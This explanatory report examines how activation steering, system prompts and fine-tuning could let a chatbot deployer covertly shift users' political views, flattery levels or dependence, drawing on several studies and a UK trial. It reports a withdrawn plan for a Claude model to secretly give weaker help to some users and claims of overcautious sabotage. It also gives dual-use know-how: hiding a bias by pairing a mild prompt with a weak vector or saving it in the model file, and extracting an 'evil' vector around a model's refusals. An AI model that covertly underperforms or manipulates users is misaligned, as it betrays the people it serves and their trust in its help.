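# Steering AI models to shape users' beliefs and dependence

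## How a company can change what its chatbot says

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained to continue text, and presents the output as one side of a conversation. The company or group that runs the model for users is its deployer, whether or not it also trained the model. A deployer can change the model's behavior by writing instructions that users do not see, training the model further, or using activation steering, which alters the numbers the model computes while it works on a reply. Researchers developed activation steering largely to study models and make them safer. In principle, these methods could also tilt what users think of a politician or a product, or deepen users' dependence, meaning continued desire for or reliance on a chatbot that is not explained by its benefit to them. Whether a company could do this unnoticed depends partly on people and partly on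 how the technology works.

### From text to activations to words

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feedforward part, which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running list at each position, called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes along the way are called its activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

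In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that many researchers use, the list of activations at each position holds 4,096 numbers. These numbers encode much about the conversation, including things nobody typed. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a tool that translates activations into sentences. Some of the sentences described traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that the model could infer from context.

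A deployer can change what a chatbot says through the system prompt, the activations or the weights. The system prompt is text that the deployer puts before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight, and the model processes it just as it processes the user's words. Steering changes the activations partway through the model's computation. Training changes the weights, the stored numbers by which each layer multiplies its input. Most of an assistant's manner comes from post-training, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant with a certain character and values. Deployers can use any of these three methods for persona control, which means setting traits such as warmth or agreeableness.

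### Adding a vector

The arithmetic of steering fits on one line:

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

The vector is a list of numbers, as long as the activation, that represents a trait or concept. The strength is a single number whose sign determines whether the model is pushed toward the trait or away from it, and whose size determines how far. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, the old activation was (0.2, 0.5), and the vector for warmth was (0.6, −0.1). At strength 2, the new activation is (0.2 + 1.2, 0.5 − 0.2), or (1.4, 0.3). At strength −1, it is (−0.4, 0.6), and the model should turn colder. The later layers process the new activation as they would any other.

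To find the vector, engineers collect examples of the trait and examples of its opposite, run both through the model, and record the activations at one layer. They then subtract one average from the other:

vector = average activation on trait examples − average activation on opposite examples

If two warm passages gave activations of (1.0, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4), their average is (0.9, 0.3). If two cold ones gave (0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3), their average is (0.3, 0.4). Subtracting the cold average from the warm one gives (0.6, −0.1), the warmth vector used above. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method in general form, using the activations at the last token of each example.

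A single pair of examples can be enough to steer a model. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner and colleagues (2025) ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" and took the difference between the activations. They multiplied this vector by a coefficient and added it at a chosen layer while the model read a new prompt beginning "I hate you because". The unsteered model continued with an insult, but with the vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This took no extra training and no change to the prompt. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), a survey of such methods, averaging over many pairs gives more robust vectors than using one.

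In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. This is a reason not to assume that each concept has its own direction inside the model and that steering simply strengthens that concept. A label such as "warmth vector" therefore describes what its makers intended, and they still have to test what the vector does at the strength they plan to use.

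### Probes and features

Engineers can also use activations for measurement, with a simple classifier called a probe that reads a property from them. In the two-number example, a probe for warmth might multiply the first number by 0.6 and the second by −0.1 and add the results. The old activation scores 0.07 and the steered one 0.81, so a threshold of 0.4 would separate them. Engineers fit a real probe's multipliers to labelled examples, and the probe takes little enough computation to run while the model is in use. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes probes that detect in real time when a model is exploiting flaws in how it is graded. A deployer could also build a probe that estimates a user's age and then choose a steering vector to suit, and none of this would appear in the conversation.

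Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to decide beforehand what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a landmark, a programming error or flattery. A deployer can monitor when a feature is active or add its direction to the activations as a steering vector. The dictionary may not be necessary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a model's individual neurons, which need no extra training or labels, steered behaviour about as well as trained tools did.

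### A steering vector is also an edit to the model

Steering sounds like something a deployer does to a model from outside while it runs, and training like something that changes the model itself. The mathematics hardly supports the distinction. Many of the steps inside a layer multiply an input *h* by a matrix of weights *W* and add a fixed list of numbers *b*, called the bias, which is as much a part of the stored model as *W* is. Adding a steering vector *v* at strength *m* to the output gives

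*Wh* + *b* + *mv* = *Wh* + (*b* + *mv*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a different bias. In the running example, suppose *Wh* is (0.1, 0.2) and *b* is (0.1, 0.3), which sum to the old activation (0.2, 0.5). Adding twice the warmth vector gives (1.4, 0.3). Changing the bias to (1.3, 0.1) without steering gives the same result. The two methods match for every input because steering always adds the same vector.

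Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, build a common framework on this identity. Full fine-tuning of a layer changes both *W* and *b*. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves *W* frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. A steering vector changes only *b*. The methods differ most in how many numbers they adjust. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million, LoRA at a typical small setting about 65,000, and steering 4,096. When Xu and colleagues varied the strength of each kind of change in two open models, the models' behaviour followed curves of very similar shape.

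The identity holds only for a vector that the deployer adds at every position, because a bias acts on every token. Turner and colleagues added theirs only at selected positions. The change also has to go into the bias. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) says that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is right if "weights" means the matrix *W*. Many recent models, including Llama, have no bias in the relevant layers, so a deployer would have to add one. Removing a direction is easier to hide. If *d* is the direction, scaled to length one, then replacing *W* with *W* − *dd*ᵀ*W* permanently deletes it from the layer's output, with no new parts and no extra computation at run time. *WAQS* (2026) extends this method to a kind of steering that varies with the input, which can also be built into the stored model.

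A company could save a steering vector into its model file and then truthfully say that it runs no steering code, so that statement would not establish whether the company steers its chatbot.

The boundary with prompting is soft as well. Bigelow and colleagues treat both methods as shifting the odds that a model acts out some concept, for instance a narcissistic persona:

log odds of the concept = log prior odds + log weight of evidence in the prompt

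Steering changes the prior odds that a persona appears, and examples in the prompt multiply those odds. If the prior odds are 1 to 100 and the prompt multiplies them by ten, the odds become 1 to 10 and the persona appears about 9% of the time. If a steering vector also multiplies the prior by ten, the odds become even and the persona appears half the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, a statistical model combining the two effects this way predicted the steered and prompted answers with an average correlation of 0.98 on held-out data. To some extent, then, a deployer can get a desired result with either text or vectors.

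### Cost, access and what a user could see

Prompting is the cheapest method for most purposes. Anyone who can send a model text can write a system prompt, including a small firm that rents a closed model from its provider. But the prompt takes up room in every conversation, and rewording it gives only coarse control. Turner and colleagues point out that a deployer can raise a steering strength by any fraction, while a prompt can change only in discrete steps. They also concede that prompting is more flexible than steering, and that fine-tuning can probably teach a model new skills that steering cannot.

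Steering requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary text-in, text-out programming interface does not provide. This limits steering to companies that run their own models and people who download models with open weights. The second group needs less expertise every year. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) provides a ready-made toolkit for steering.

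| Method | Cost to the deployer | Who can use it | What a user could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Some writing, plus space in every conversation | Anyone with access to the model, even through a rented interface | Usually nothing, though users sometimes coax a model into repeating the text |
| Activation steering | A few runs over contrasting examples, then testing | The model's provider, or anyone running open weights | Changed replies only; there is no hidden text to extract |
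| Fine-tuning | Training data and computing time | The provider, anyone with open weights, and customers of providers that sell fine-tuning | Changed replies; with open weights, an expert can compare the new file with the old |

Whoever builds a chatbot's interface decides how much of the steering users see, and the technique can be used openly. In *Steerable Chatbots*, Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025) designed chat interfaces that let users control the steering. A person who wants restaurant tips can move the model towards budget or luxury places, and the suggestions change from Olive Garden to a Michelin-starred restaurant.

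### Golden Gate Claude

The public was first able to talk to a steered model in May 2024. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had just published research that identified millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that became active at any mention or picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. The company turned that feature up and put the altered model on its website. *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's announcement, gave examples of what to expect. Asked how to spend ten dollars, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model in which the cook pours warm chocolate over the bridge.

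Anthropic ran the demonstration openly. Users had to click a bridge logo to reach the model, and Anthropic warned them beside its answers that it was experimental and that they should not expect "reasonable" responses. Anthropic took the model down after 24 hours. It also explained that it had neither given Claude a system prompt to play a bridge nor fine-tuned it on extra data.

Few users could have missed the effect, because Anthropic had picked an absurd subject and steered the model strongly towards it. A few days later, in *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024), the UCSF NeuroAI Lab, a university research group, asked readers to imagine the same method making a model more favourable to a given politician. The lab had no evidence that anyone had done so. But the worry is reasonable, since the formula is the same whichever concept the vector stands for, and a small push on a contested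 subject would be far harder to spot than a bridge in a recipe. Experiments are needed to show how well small pushes work.

### Hidden steering in a product on general release

Apart from that labelled demonstration, no company appears to have said outright that it steers activations in a live consumer product. Anthropic has come closest. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with a 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and safeguards. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes a passage from the card that Anthropic later withdrew. According to the passage, Fable would give weaker help to users who wanted to build frontier language models, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". They would work through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient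 fine-tuning", the last being a family of low-compute training methods that includes LoRA. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers objected loudly. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the company was backing away from the policy by 11 June. Such requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In late November, Anthropic denied having trained Claude to sabotage users' work and attributed some recent reports of sabotage to the model being overcautious, according to *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026).

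It remains unclear whether Anthropic ever used steering vectors in these safeguards. The revised *System Card* (2026) says that the first version "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and that the company launched it. Anthropic therefore did alter the model's behaviour in use, for perhaps two days. Runtime modification could mean a steering vector, a rewritten prompt, or a small set of fine-tuned weights switched in for certain requests. The aim was to withhold technical help from possible competitors rather than to change anyone's opinions. Still, a leading developer considered hidden steering a practical option for a product on general release, and outsiders learned of it because the developer chose to publish it. No comparable statement from another company has been found, but this is weak evidence that others abstain, since a company has little reason to volunteer one.

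### Covert influence and ordinary design

Improper steering can't be defined as a departure from how a model behaves when left alone, because no such baseline exists. Anthropic states in the system card that post-training aims at an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, which the company wrote. Other developers make their own choices. Even small technical settings affect how a model presents itself. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) examined eight open models and their habit of prefacing answers with phrases like "I'm just an AI". The habit depended heavily on the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking. The template made these disclaimers more common, and removing it made them rarer and phrases like "I feel" more common. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the activations that produced the same change. Neither way of speaking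 is the model's natural one, and a company that deploys a model has to choose some settings.

Covert influence is a deployer's deliberate attempt to change a user's beliefs or choices without telling the user its purpose. A company that adds a warmth vector because customers dislike curt answers is making an ordinary design choice. A second company might add the same vector at the same strength because it found that warm replies make users more likely to accept its product recommendations. If it does not tell users this reason, it is covertly influencing them, even though the two chatbots may produce identical sentences. An investigator could not distinguish the two cases from transcripts alone and would need evidence of purpose, such as the company's instructions to its engineers or the measure it used to choose the vector's strength.

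Some cases are hard to classify. Training on users' ratings can unintentionally make a model sycophantic, meaning that it tells people what they want to hear. That is a defect, possibly a serious one, but it isn't deliberate. It becomes deliberate if the company measures the flattery, sees that it keeps people coming back and leaves it in for that reason. Fable's first safeguards are hard to classify for a different reason. Anthropic had published their purpose, but in a document that few users would open, and someone who received weakened advice had no sign of it at the time. The safeguards also acted on the quality of technical help, which affects a user's choices only indirectly.

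The definition also covers conduct that many people would accept. Without disclosing it, a tutoring service might steer its model to withhold answers so that pupils work harder, or a health service might steer its model to encourage lonely callers to phone a friend. Whether the benefit to users justifies the secrecy is a separate question, and people can debate it only once someone knows about the steering.

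## What activation steering can and cannot control

Golden Gate Claude showed that strongly steering a model towards one concept can make that concept dominate its answers. A deployer who wanted to shift users' opinions unnoticed would need steering that changes the model's attitudes and manner, works across many different questions and doesn't degrade the prose. Researchers have tested steering on enough kinds of behaviour to say roughly where it can do this. Nearly all their evidence comes from open models with about half a billion to 70 billion parameters, and most of it from models with around eight billion, which are small by the standards of late 2026. The experiments measured only what models wrote. Some used human raters, but none tested whether steered text changed anyone's mind.

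### Fifty behaviours in one model

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on fifty behaviours of five kinds, using Llama-3.1-8B. For prompting, they used a one-line instruction that began "You are" and described the character. To build each steering vector, they wrote five prompts that call for the behaviour and five that call for its opposite or for neutral conduct. They paired every prompt with twenty questions and took the difference between the two sets' average activations at one middle layer. They then tested each behaviour on 1,000 questions. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, how coherent it was and whether it stuck to the question.

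| Kind of behaviour | Examples | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Sycophancy, deception, inventing facts | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Style and format, the remaining kind, followed no clear pattern. Steering reliably produced double spacing but was often worse than a prompt at producing capital letters. Results also varied widely within each kind, which the averages don't show. Compared with prompting the same model, steering raised the score for inventing facts by more than 60 points and greatly raised the scores for sycophancy and power-seeking, but it lowered the score for psychopathy.

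Steered answers were much less coherent and relevant than prompted ones. They averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88, and 44.0 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all the trials, so they may include steering strengths that a sensible deployer would not choose. As Bas and Novak increased the strength, the behaviour became more pronounced up to a moderate level and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

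The ranking in the table is less certain than its precise scores suggest. When Bas and Novak systematically varied the steering strength, persona archetypes and style cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner, which is hard to reconcile with the headline scores. They also acknowledge that an automatic judge may give caricatures higher scores. Still, public figures rank last in both analyses, and a 38-point gap is too large to attribute to the judge's bias.

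A deployer could not have predicted any of these results from the vectors. Across the fifty behaviours, the distance between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045). A larger set of examples did help, at least for the vegan persona, where the model tolerated stronger steering before its prose broke down.

### Why manner moves more easily than knowledge

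Bas and Novak explain this difference by what each behaviour requires. Agreeableness changes how a model says things, whatever the subject. Playing Marie Curie requires different facts for different questions, such as radium in one answer and Warsaw in the next. The steering vector is the same for every question, so it can affect the style of every sentence but can't supply the specific fact each answer needs. With a prompt, the name "Marie Curie" stays in the text, and the attention part of each layer can use it whenever a question calls for a new fact. Bas and Novak did not test this mechanism directly, and they steered at only one layer, so another layer might handle knowledge better.

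If the explanation is right, steering can easily produce much of what a manipulative deployer might want, such as warmth, flattery, confidence and a readiness to agree. Steering would have more difficulty making a model state a specific claim about a candidate or recommend a named product under specified conditions, so a prompt is better suited to those tasks.

Steering also adds little to a trait that the model already shows strongly. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) mapped 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points from it. A steerable trait starts below 70 and gains at least 10. An intractable trait starts low and stays there, or yields no usable vector. All nine traits of a good task-performing agent, such as resourcefulness,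 were natural in both models. The largest gains were in hyperbole, invented facts and sycophancy, which training had kept out of the models' default behavior.

Seventeen of the traits described how a therapist might behave, and a psychologist who had not seen the steering results judged ten of them undesirable. Neither model showed any of the ten by default. Steering could bring out some of these, including premature reassurance and boundary-violating intimacy. A company that wants users to depend on its chatbot could plausibly use such traits.

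Steering worked on 16 of 19 general traits in Qwen but only seven in gpt-oss, which also refused to write the example texts for an "evil" vector. Zeng and colleagues got around this by extracting the vector from a fine-tuned copy and adding it to the original model. The vector worked there, although some refusals remained in the model's written reasoning. A model's refusal to write the example texts is therefore weak protection against someone who has its weights.

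Bas and Novak cite Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that some shifted in the opposite direction from the one intended.

### Steering as an addition to the log-odds

How much a given push matters depends on where the model starts. Bigelow and colleagues, who treat prompting and steering as two ways of shifting the same odds, derive a simple rule for this. Suppose an activation contains an amount β of a concept's direction, and suppose a probe can read the concept from it. The log-odds of the concept, meaning the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence, then have the form *a*β + *b*, where *a* and *b* are constants. Adding the direction at strength *m* turns β into β + *m*, which gives

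new log-odds = *a*(β + *m*) + *b* = old log-odds + *am*

If a model gives a slanted answer to some question 20% of the time, the odds of that answer are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and the log-odds are −1.39. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, they become 0.61, the odds become 1.84, and the probability becomes 1.84/2.84, or about 65%. The same addition raises a probability of 1% to about 7%, and 50% to 88%. Adding 0.2 raises 20% to about 23.4%. No user would notice that change from a few conversations, but it produces about 34,000 more slanted answers per million.

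Bigelow and colleagues tested the rule mainly with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, in models of seven to nine billion parameters. The predicted S-shaped curve appeared at moderate steering strengths and broke down at large ones. Usually only one or a few layers responded. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, phi-4-mini. Applying the rule to a slanted essay on taxation is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one at low steering strengths.

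The conversation itself adds to the log-odds too. In the full formula,

log-odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*ᵏ

*N* is the number of earlier exchanges in which the assistant already behaved in the target way. γ and *k* are constants fitted to the model, with *k* below 1 because each new example adds less than the last. If *b* = −6, γ = 1 and *k* = 0.5, for example, the odds without steering become even after 36 such exchanges, since the square root of 36 is 6. If steering adds 2, it takes only 16. In the experiments, the predicted tipping points closely matched the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.97. A vector that looks harmless in a company's tests on short chats could therefore push the model into the target behavior in a long one.

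### Political slant

To steer a model's politics, a deployer first needs a direction that separates left from right. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) looked for one in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer. They found that the heads represent political perspective linearly, which means that simple arithmetic can read the representation and, in principle, shift it.

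Other papers have since published methods for steering a model's political leaning. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a probe to every attention head to tell liberal from conservative text, then adds a vector to the heads where the probes respond best. The vector is the usual difference of averages, scaled to how much each head normally varies along that line. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) works on whole layers in two seven-billion-parameter models. It finds the strongest ideological signal in the middle layers, while the early layers carry mostly wording and the last ones fluency. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a single vector that engineers can use to estimate where a model places a sentence between left and right, or add to push the model's answers either way. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026)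 sets out to locate and steer a single partisan direction.

Several of these researchers want to reduce bias, but their methods can increase it equally well if someone reverses the sign of the steering strength. Even an honest attempt to steer a model back to the centre requires somebody to decide where the centre is.

### Slanted summaries and invented facts

Tone and choice of focus can also slant running prose. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, measured both in summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers. They used thirteen models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and built each steering vector from 100 pairs of texts. The smallest Llama, with one billion parameters, wrote news summaries with an average sentiment of −0.08, where 0 is neutral. A prompt asking for an optimistic view raised this to 0.27. Steering raised it to 0.20 at strength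 1 and to 0.79 at strength 2. Focus on a chosen topic rose from 0.14 to 0.16 with either a prompt or steering at strength 1, and to 0.25 with steering at strength 2.

Beyond strength 2, the models made up facts in their summaries to match the steering, such as happy events that the article never mentioned, or grim details when the steering was negative. At still higher strengths, they repeated a few words over and over. Steering for sentiment caused more fabrication than steering for reading level. A careless deployer could therefore publish falsehoods unintentionally, but these would also be the easiest errors for a reader with the original article to catch.

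Steering produced little toxic language until its strength reached 2, when the text was already breaking down. Safety training had probably suppressed the toxicity. This is hard to reconcile with Bas and Novak's conclusion that simple arithmetic on activations is enough to bypass safety training. The results may differ because developers train models more effectively against abuse than against flattery or invented facts. When Braun and colleagues combined steering with a prompt that encouraged toxicity, they obtained toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete collapse in quality.

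### A politer buyer at about the same price

Changing a model's manner does not guarantee a different outcome. In *From Passive to Persuasive*, Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B play a buyer on Craigslist and Mistral-7B play the seller. They identified the layers that most influenced cooperative bargaining, then added vectors for counter-offers and strategic politeness to those layers.

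In 515 longer negotiations, steering changed the buyer's manner a lot. The share of its messages that expressed gratitude rose from 18% to 51%. Indirect requests rose from 12% to 45%, and blunt requests fell from 47% to 21%. With steering, the price improved by 0.71% relative to the original sale, compared with 0.25% without it. Chance could explain both this difference and the small rise in the number of agreements.

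The one exception came when Chebrolu and colleagues steered only a single reply. Across 5,155 negotiations, the buyer's result moved from 0.31% worse than the original price without steering to 0.52% better with it, a tiny but statistically significant gain. But a buyer given a written instruction to bargain well got a price 0.40% better than the original, which was not significantly different from the result with steering.

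Manner may still affect outcomes. The sample of longer negotiations was small enough to miss a modest effect, and the seller was a language model, which may respond to courtesy quite differently from a person. But the study does show that a deployer can't infer influence from style, so a vector that makes replies noticeably warmer still has to be tested on whatever the deployer wants to change.

Chebrolu and colleagues also steered the model towards emotional support, and three people rated the replies without knowing which were steered. On a five-point scale, single steered replies averaged 3.53, unsteered ones 2.54 and prompted ones 2.20. Only the advantages over prompting and over a cruder form of steering remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and some conditions had only about a dozen replies. The vector also added warmth whether or not the context called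 for it. When told only that somebody's companions on a sledding trip were "My roommates", the steered model answered, "You have grown up into such an amazing person."

### Side effects in the prose

Most studies of steering check quality with a single number, such as a coherence score. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at what else changes in the text. They steered three models with eight or nine billion parameters on eleven subjects, including gay rights, the use of force and the pursuit of wealth. A judging model compared steered and unsteered answers on fifteen qualities, such as formality, use of evidence and depth of reasoning.

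Of 495 tests, one for each combination of model, subject and quality, 86% showed a significant shift. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94% of the relevant tests, more contradictory in 91% and more metaphorical in 76%. The direction of change varied more for evidence and formality. Steered answers offered less evidence in 49% of tests but more in 33%, and they were less formal in 46% but more formal in 30%. With thousands of answers, even slight changes can reach significance, but the shifts towards ambiguity and contradiction were also highly consistent from one answer to the next. Standard fluency measures would have missed most of these shifts, since none of the qualities correlated with them above 0.38.

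When steering shifts another quality of a model's answers, a deployer can partly correct the shift by adding or subtracting a second vector for that quality. In the cases that Adarsh and colleagues tried, the correction restored the original level 78% of the time, and the steered behaviour survived in about 93% of answers. These were favourable cases, covering six of the fifteen qualities, in which steering had moved an answer from one end of the scale to the other. A company would not know in advance whether this would happen in a live conversation. The method corrected repetition in only 48% of attempts. A person read 484 of the successful corrections and found 74% free of defects. Still, a company worried that vague or contradictory answers would reveal its steering could use this method to make them less frequent.

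### The dispute over sparse autoencoder features

All the vectors so far came from contrasting examples. Golden Gate Claude instead used a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and researchers disagree about how well such features steer models. The dispute began with AxBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues (2025), which rates a steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Simple alternatives beat sparse autoencoders on this test, and prompting did best.

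In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with more understandable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 autoencoders on three models and found a rank correlation of only 0.298 between the two. This means that in about 65% of pairs, the autoencoder with the more understandable features was also the better one for steering, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing features by how much they change the model's next-word probabilities raised steering scores by an average of 52.52% over the best earlier selection method. Among features chosen this way, the link between understandability and steering performance disappeared.

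Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the features used in AxBench were badly labelled. They labelled features by matching them to the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the strength separately for each feature. The features then scored close to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still behind prompting. This supports features as a steering technique but does little for a deployer with a particular aim. Jørgensen and Hansen screened features for their likely power to steer and kept only the best-matched ones, and the dictionary may not contain a good feature for, say, sympathy with one party's housing policy. A company that wants a specific slant can instead write contrasting examples of it and build the vector directly.

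### The same vector under another persona

Engineers usually extract vectors while the model is acting as its default assistant, but many products give it a different character. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted the same traits under other personas and found that the model represented some of them, such as assertiveness, differently depending on the character it was playing. These differences affected how well vectors steered the model and how well probes measured the traits. This is a problem for anyone hoping to detect steering with a standard probe, and for a deployer who builds a vector on the default assistant and reuses it in a flirtatious companion.

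The shift may affect more than the model's manner. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a direction that Gilg and colleagues (2026) identified, which tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default assistant, this direction responds strongly to creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model plays an evil character, the same direction responds strongly to the phishing email. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found something similar for a direction that separates statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

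Steering one trait doesn't always change related traits either. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, vectors for doubting or scrutinising characters reduced sycophancy in two models, and the models remained accurate when the user was right. Vectors for agreeable characters did not increase sycophancy by a comparable amount. Bas and Novak, and Zeng and colleagues, both raised sycophancy considerably, but with vectors made for that purpose. A company that makes a model more agreeable because customers like it will not necessarily make it more sycophantic.

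### What steering adds to a system prompt

For most purposes, a deployer would do better with a prompt than with steering. Braun and colleagues tested both on summaries and found that steering gave stronger control in small models, but the two were about equal in larger ones, which follow instructions better. Prompting also barely reduced the quality of the summaries. It is clearly the better choice for talking points, product names and complete characters.

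Steering is more attractive to a company that runs a small model cheaply, or that wants a trait the model seldom shows when asked. It can also be applied at very low strength, which suits a deployer who would be satisfied with moving a figure from 20% to 23%. The strongest results came from combining steering with a prompt. In Gemma 12B, a prompt plus steering at strength 0.5 shifted the sentiment of summaries as far as steering alone did at about 1.5. The lower strength matters because invented facts and repetition become more common as strength increases, although the combination also damaged the text at high strengths. A deployer who wanted to hide a bias would therefore probably combine a mild instruction with a weak steering vector, and anyone who obtained the system prompt would see only the mild instruction.

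The other possible advantage is persistence. Users can often get a chatbot to drop a manner set by a prompt by asking it to, but in a 2025 UK trial, the relationship-seeking behavior produced by a steering vector persisted despite such requests.

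## A steered chatbot and users' attachment: the UK trial of 2025

The largest experiment on people talking to a steered model appears to be a UK trial that ran from April to June 2025. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave 2,028 adults a chatbot to talk to every weekday for four weeks and used a steering vector to vary how strongly its replies encouraged friendship. Most of the team worked at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. Because the differences in the chatbot's manner came from activation steering rather than hidden instructions, the trial is the most direct evidence on whether a deployer could deepen users' dependence by steering.

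### Training a vector on paired replies

Kirk and colleagues trained their vector instead of subtracting one average activation from another. Three language models wrote 5,510 cases, each with two possible replies to a user who might want a fact or emotional support. One reply had jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user, while the other was formal and impersonal. Another model graded the cases, and the team kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. They split the longer conversations at each turn, which gave them 15,896 training examples.

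The training method, Bidirectional Preference Optimization, leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the numbers in the vector. For each pair, it compares how likely the model is to write each reply with and without the vector:

margin = log [P(warm, steered) / P(warm, unsteered)] − log [P(cold, steered) / P(cold, unsteered)]

Suppose the unsteered model gives the warm reply a probability of 0.02 and the cold one 0.04, and adding the vector changes these to 0.04 and 0.01. (Real probabilities for whole replies are far smaller.) The warm reply is now twice as likely as before and the cold one a quarter as likely, so the margin is log 2 − log 0.25, or 2.08. The method converts this into a penalty:

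penalty = −log σ(0.1 × margin)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A vector with no effect has a margin of 0 and a penalty of 0.69, while the vector in the example has a penalty of 0.59. Training repeatedly adjusts the vector to lower the average penalty. For a random half of the examples, the method subtracts the vector and reverses the sign of the margin, so that the same vector can make the model warmer or colder.

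The team trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama. They chose one for layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B because it strongly changed the model's manner with little loss of coherence. They added it at every token, so a company could in principle save a vector like this in its model file as a bias term.

### Five versions of one chatbot

Participants talked to the model at one of five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), where 0 was ordinary Llama. An automatic grader scored how relationship-seeking the replies were on a scale from 1 to 10, and each unit of strength raised the score by 2.39 points. Persona prompts describing the same range of manners changed the score by only 0.78 points per unit in GPT-4o and 1.83 in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

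Before the main trial, 297 people rated conversations at various steering strengths. Perceived warmth rose linearly with steering strength, while coherence ratings showed no significant trend. People could therefore see how friendly a version was, but they had no way to tell whether a vector, a prompt or ordinary training had made it so.

Kirk and colleagues recruited participants to match the UK census on age, gender and race, and randomly assigned about 400 to each strength. They also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional topics, such as health, career and relationships, and the other half to debate UK policy with the model arguing in favour. Finally, they randomised whether the model had a memory, which consisted of GPT-4o's summaries of earlier conversations, added to the system prompt. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Of the 1,996 people who had at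 least one conversation, 1,820 stayed to the end, and the dropout rate did not differ between versions.

A separate group of 1,506 people had one session with the chatbot and answered further questions after a month without it. The team did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so comparisons between a month of use and a single session are weaker evidence than comparisons within either group.

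The table shows the average result after repeated use for the two warmer versions minus the average for the two colder ones. All ratings are on scales from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Warmer minus colder versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
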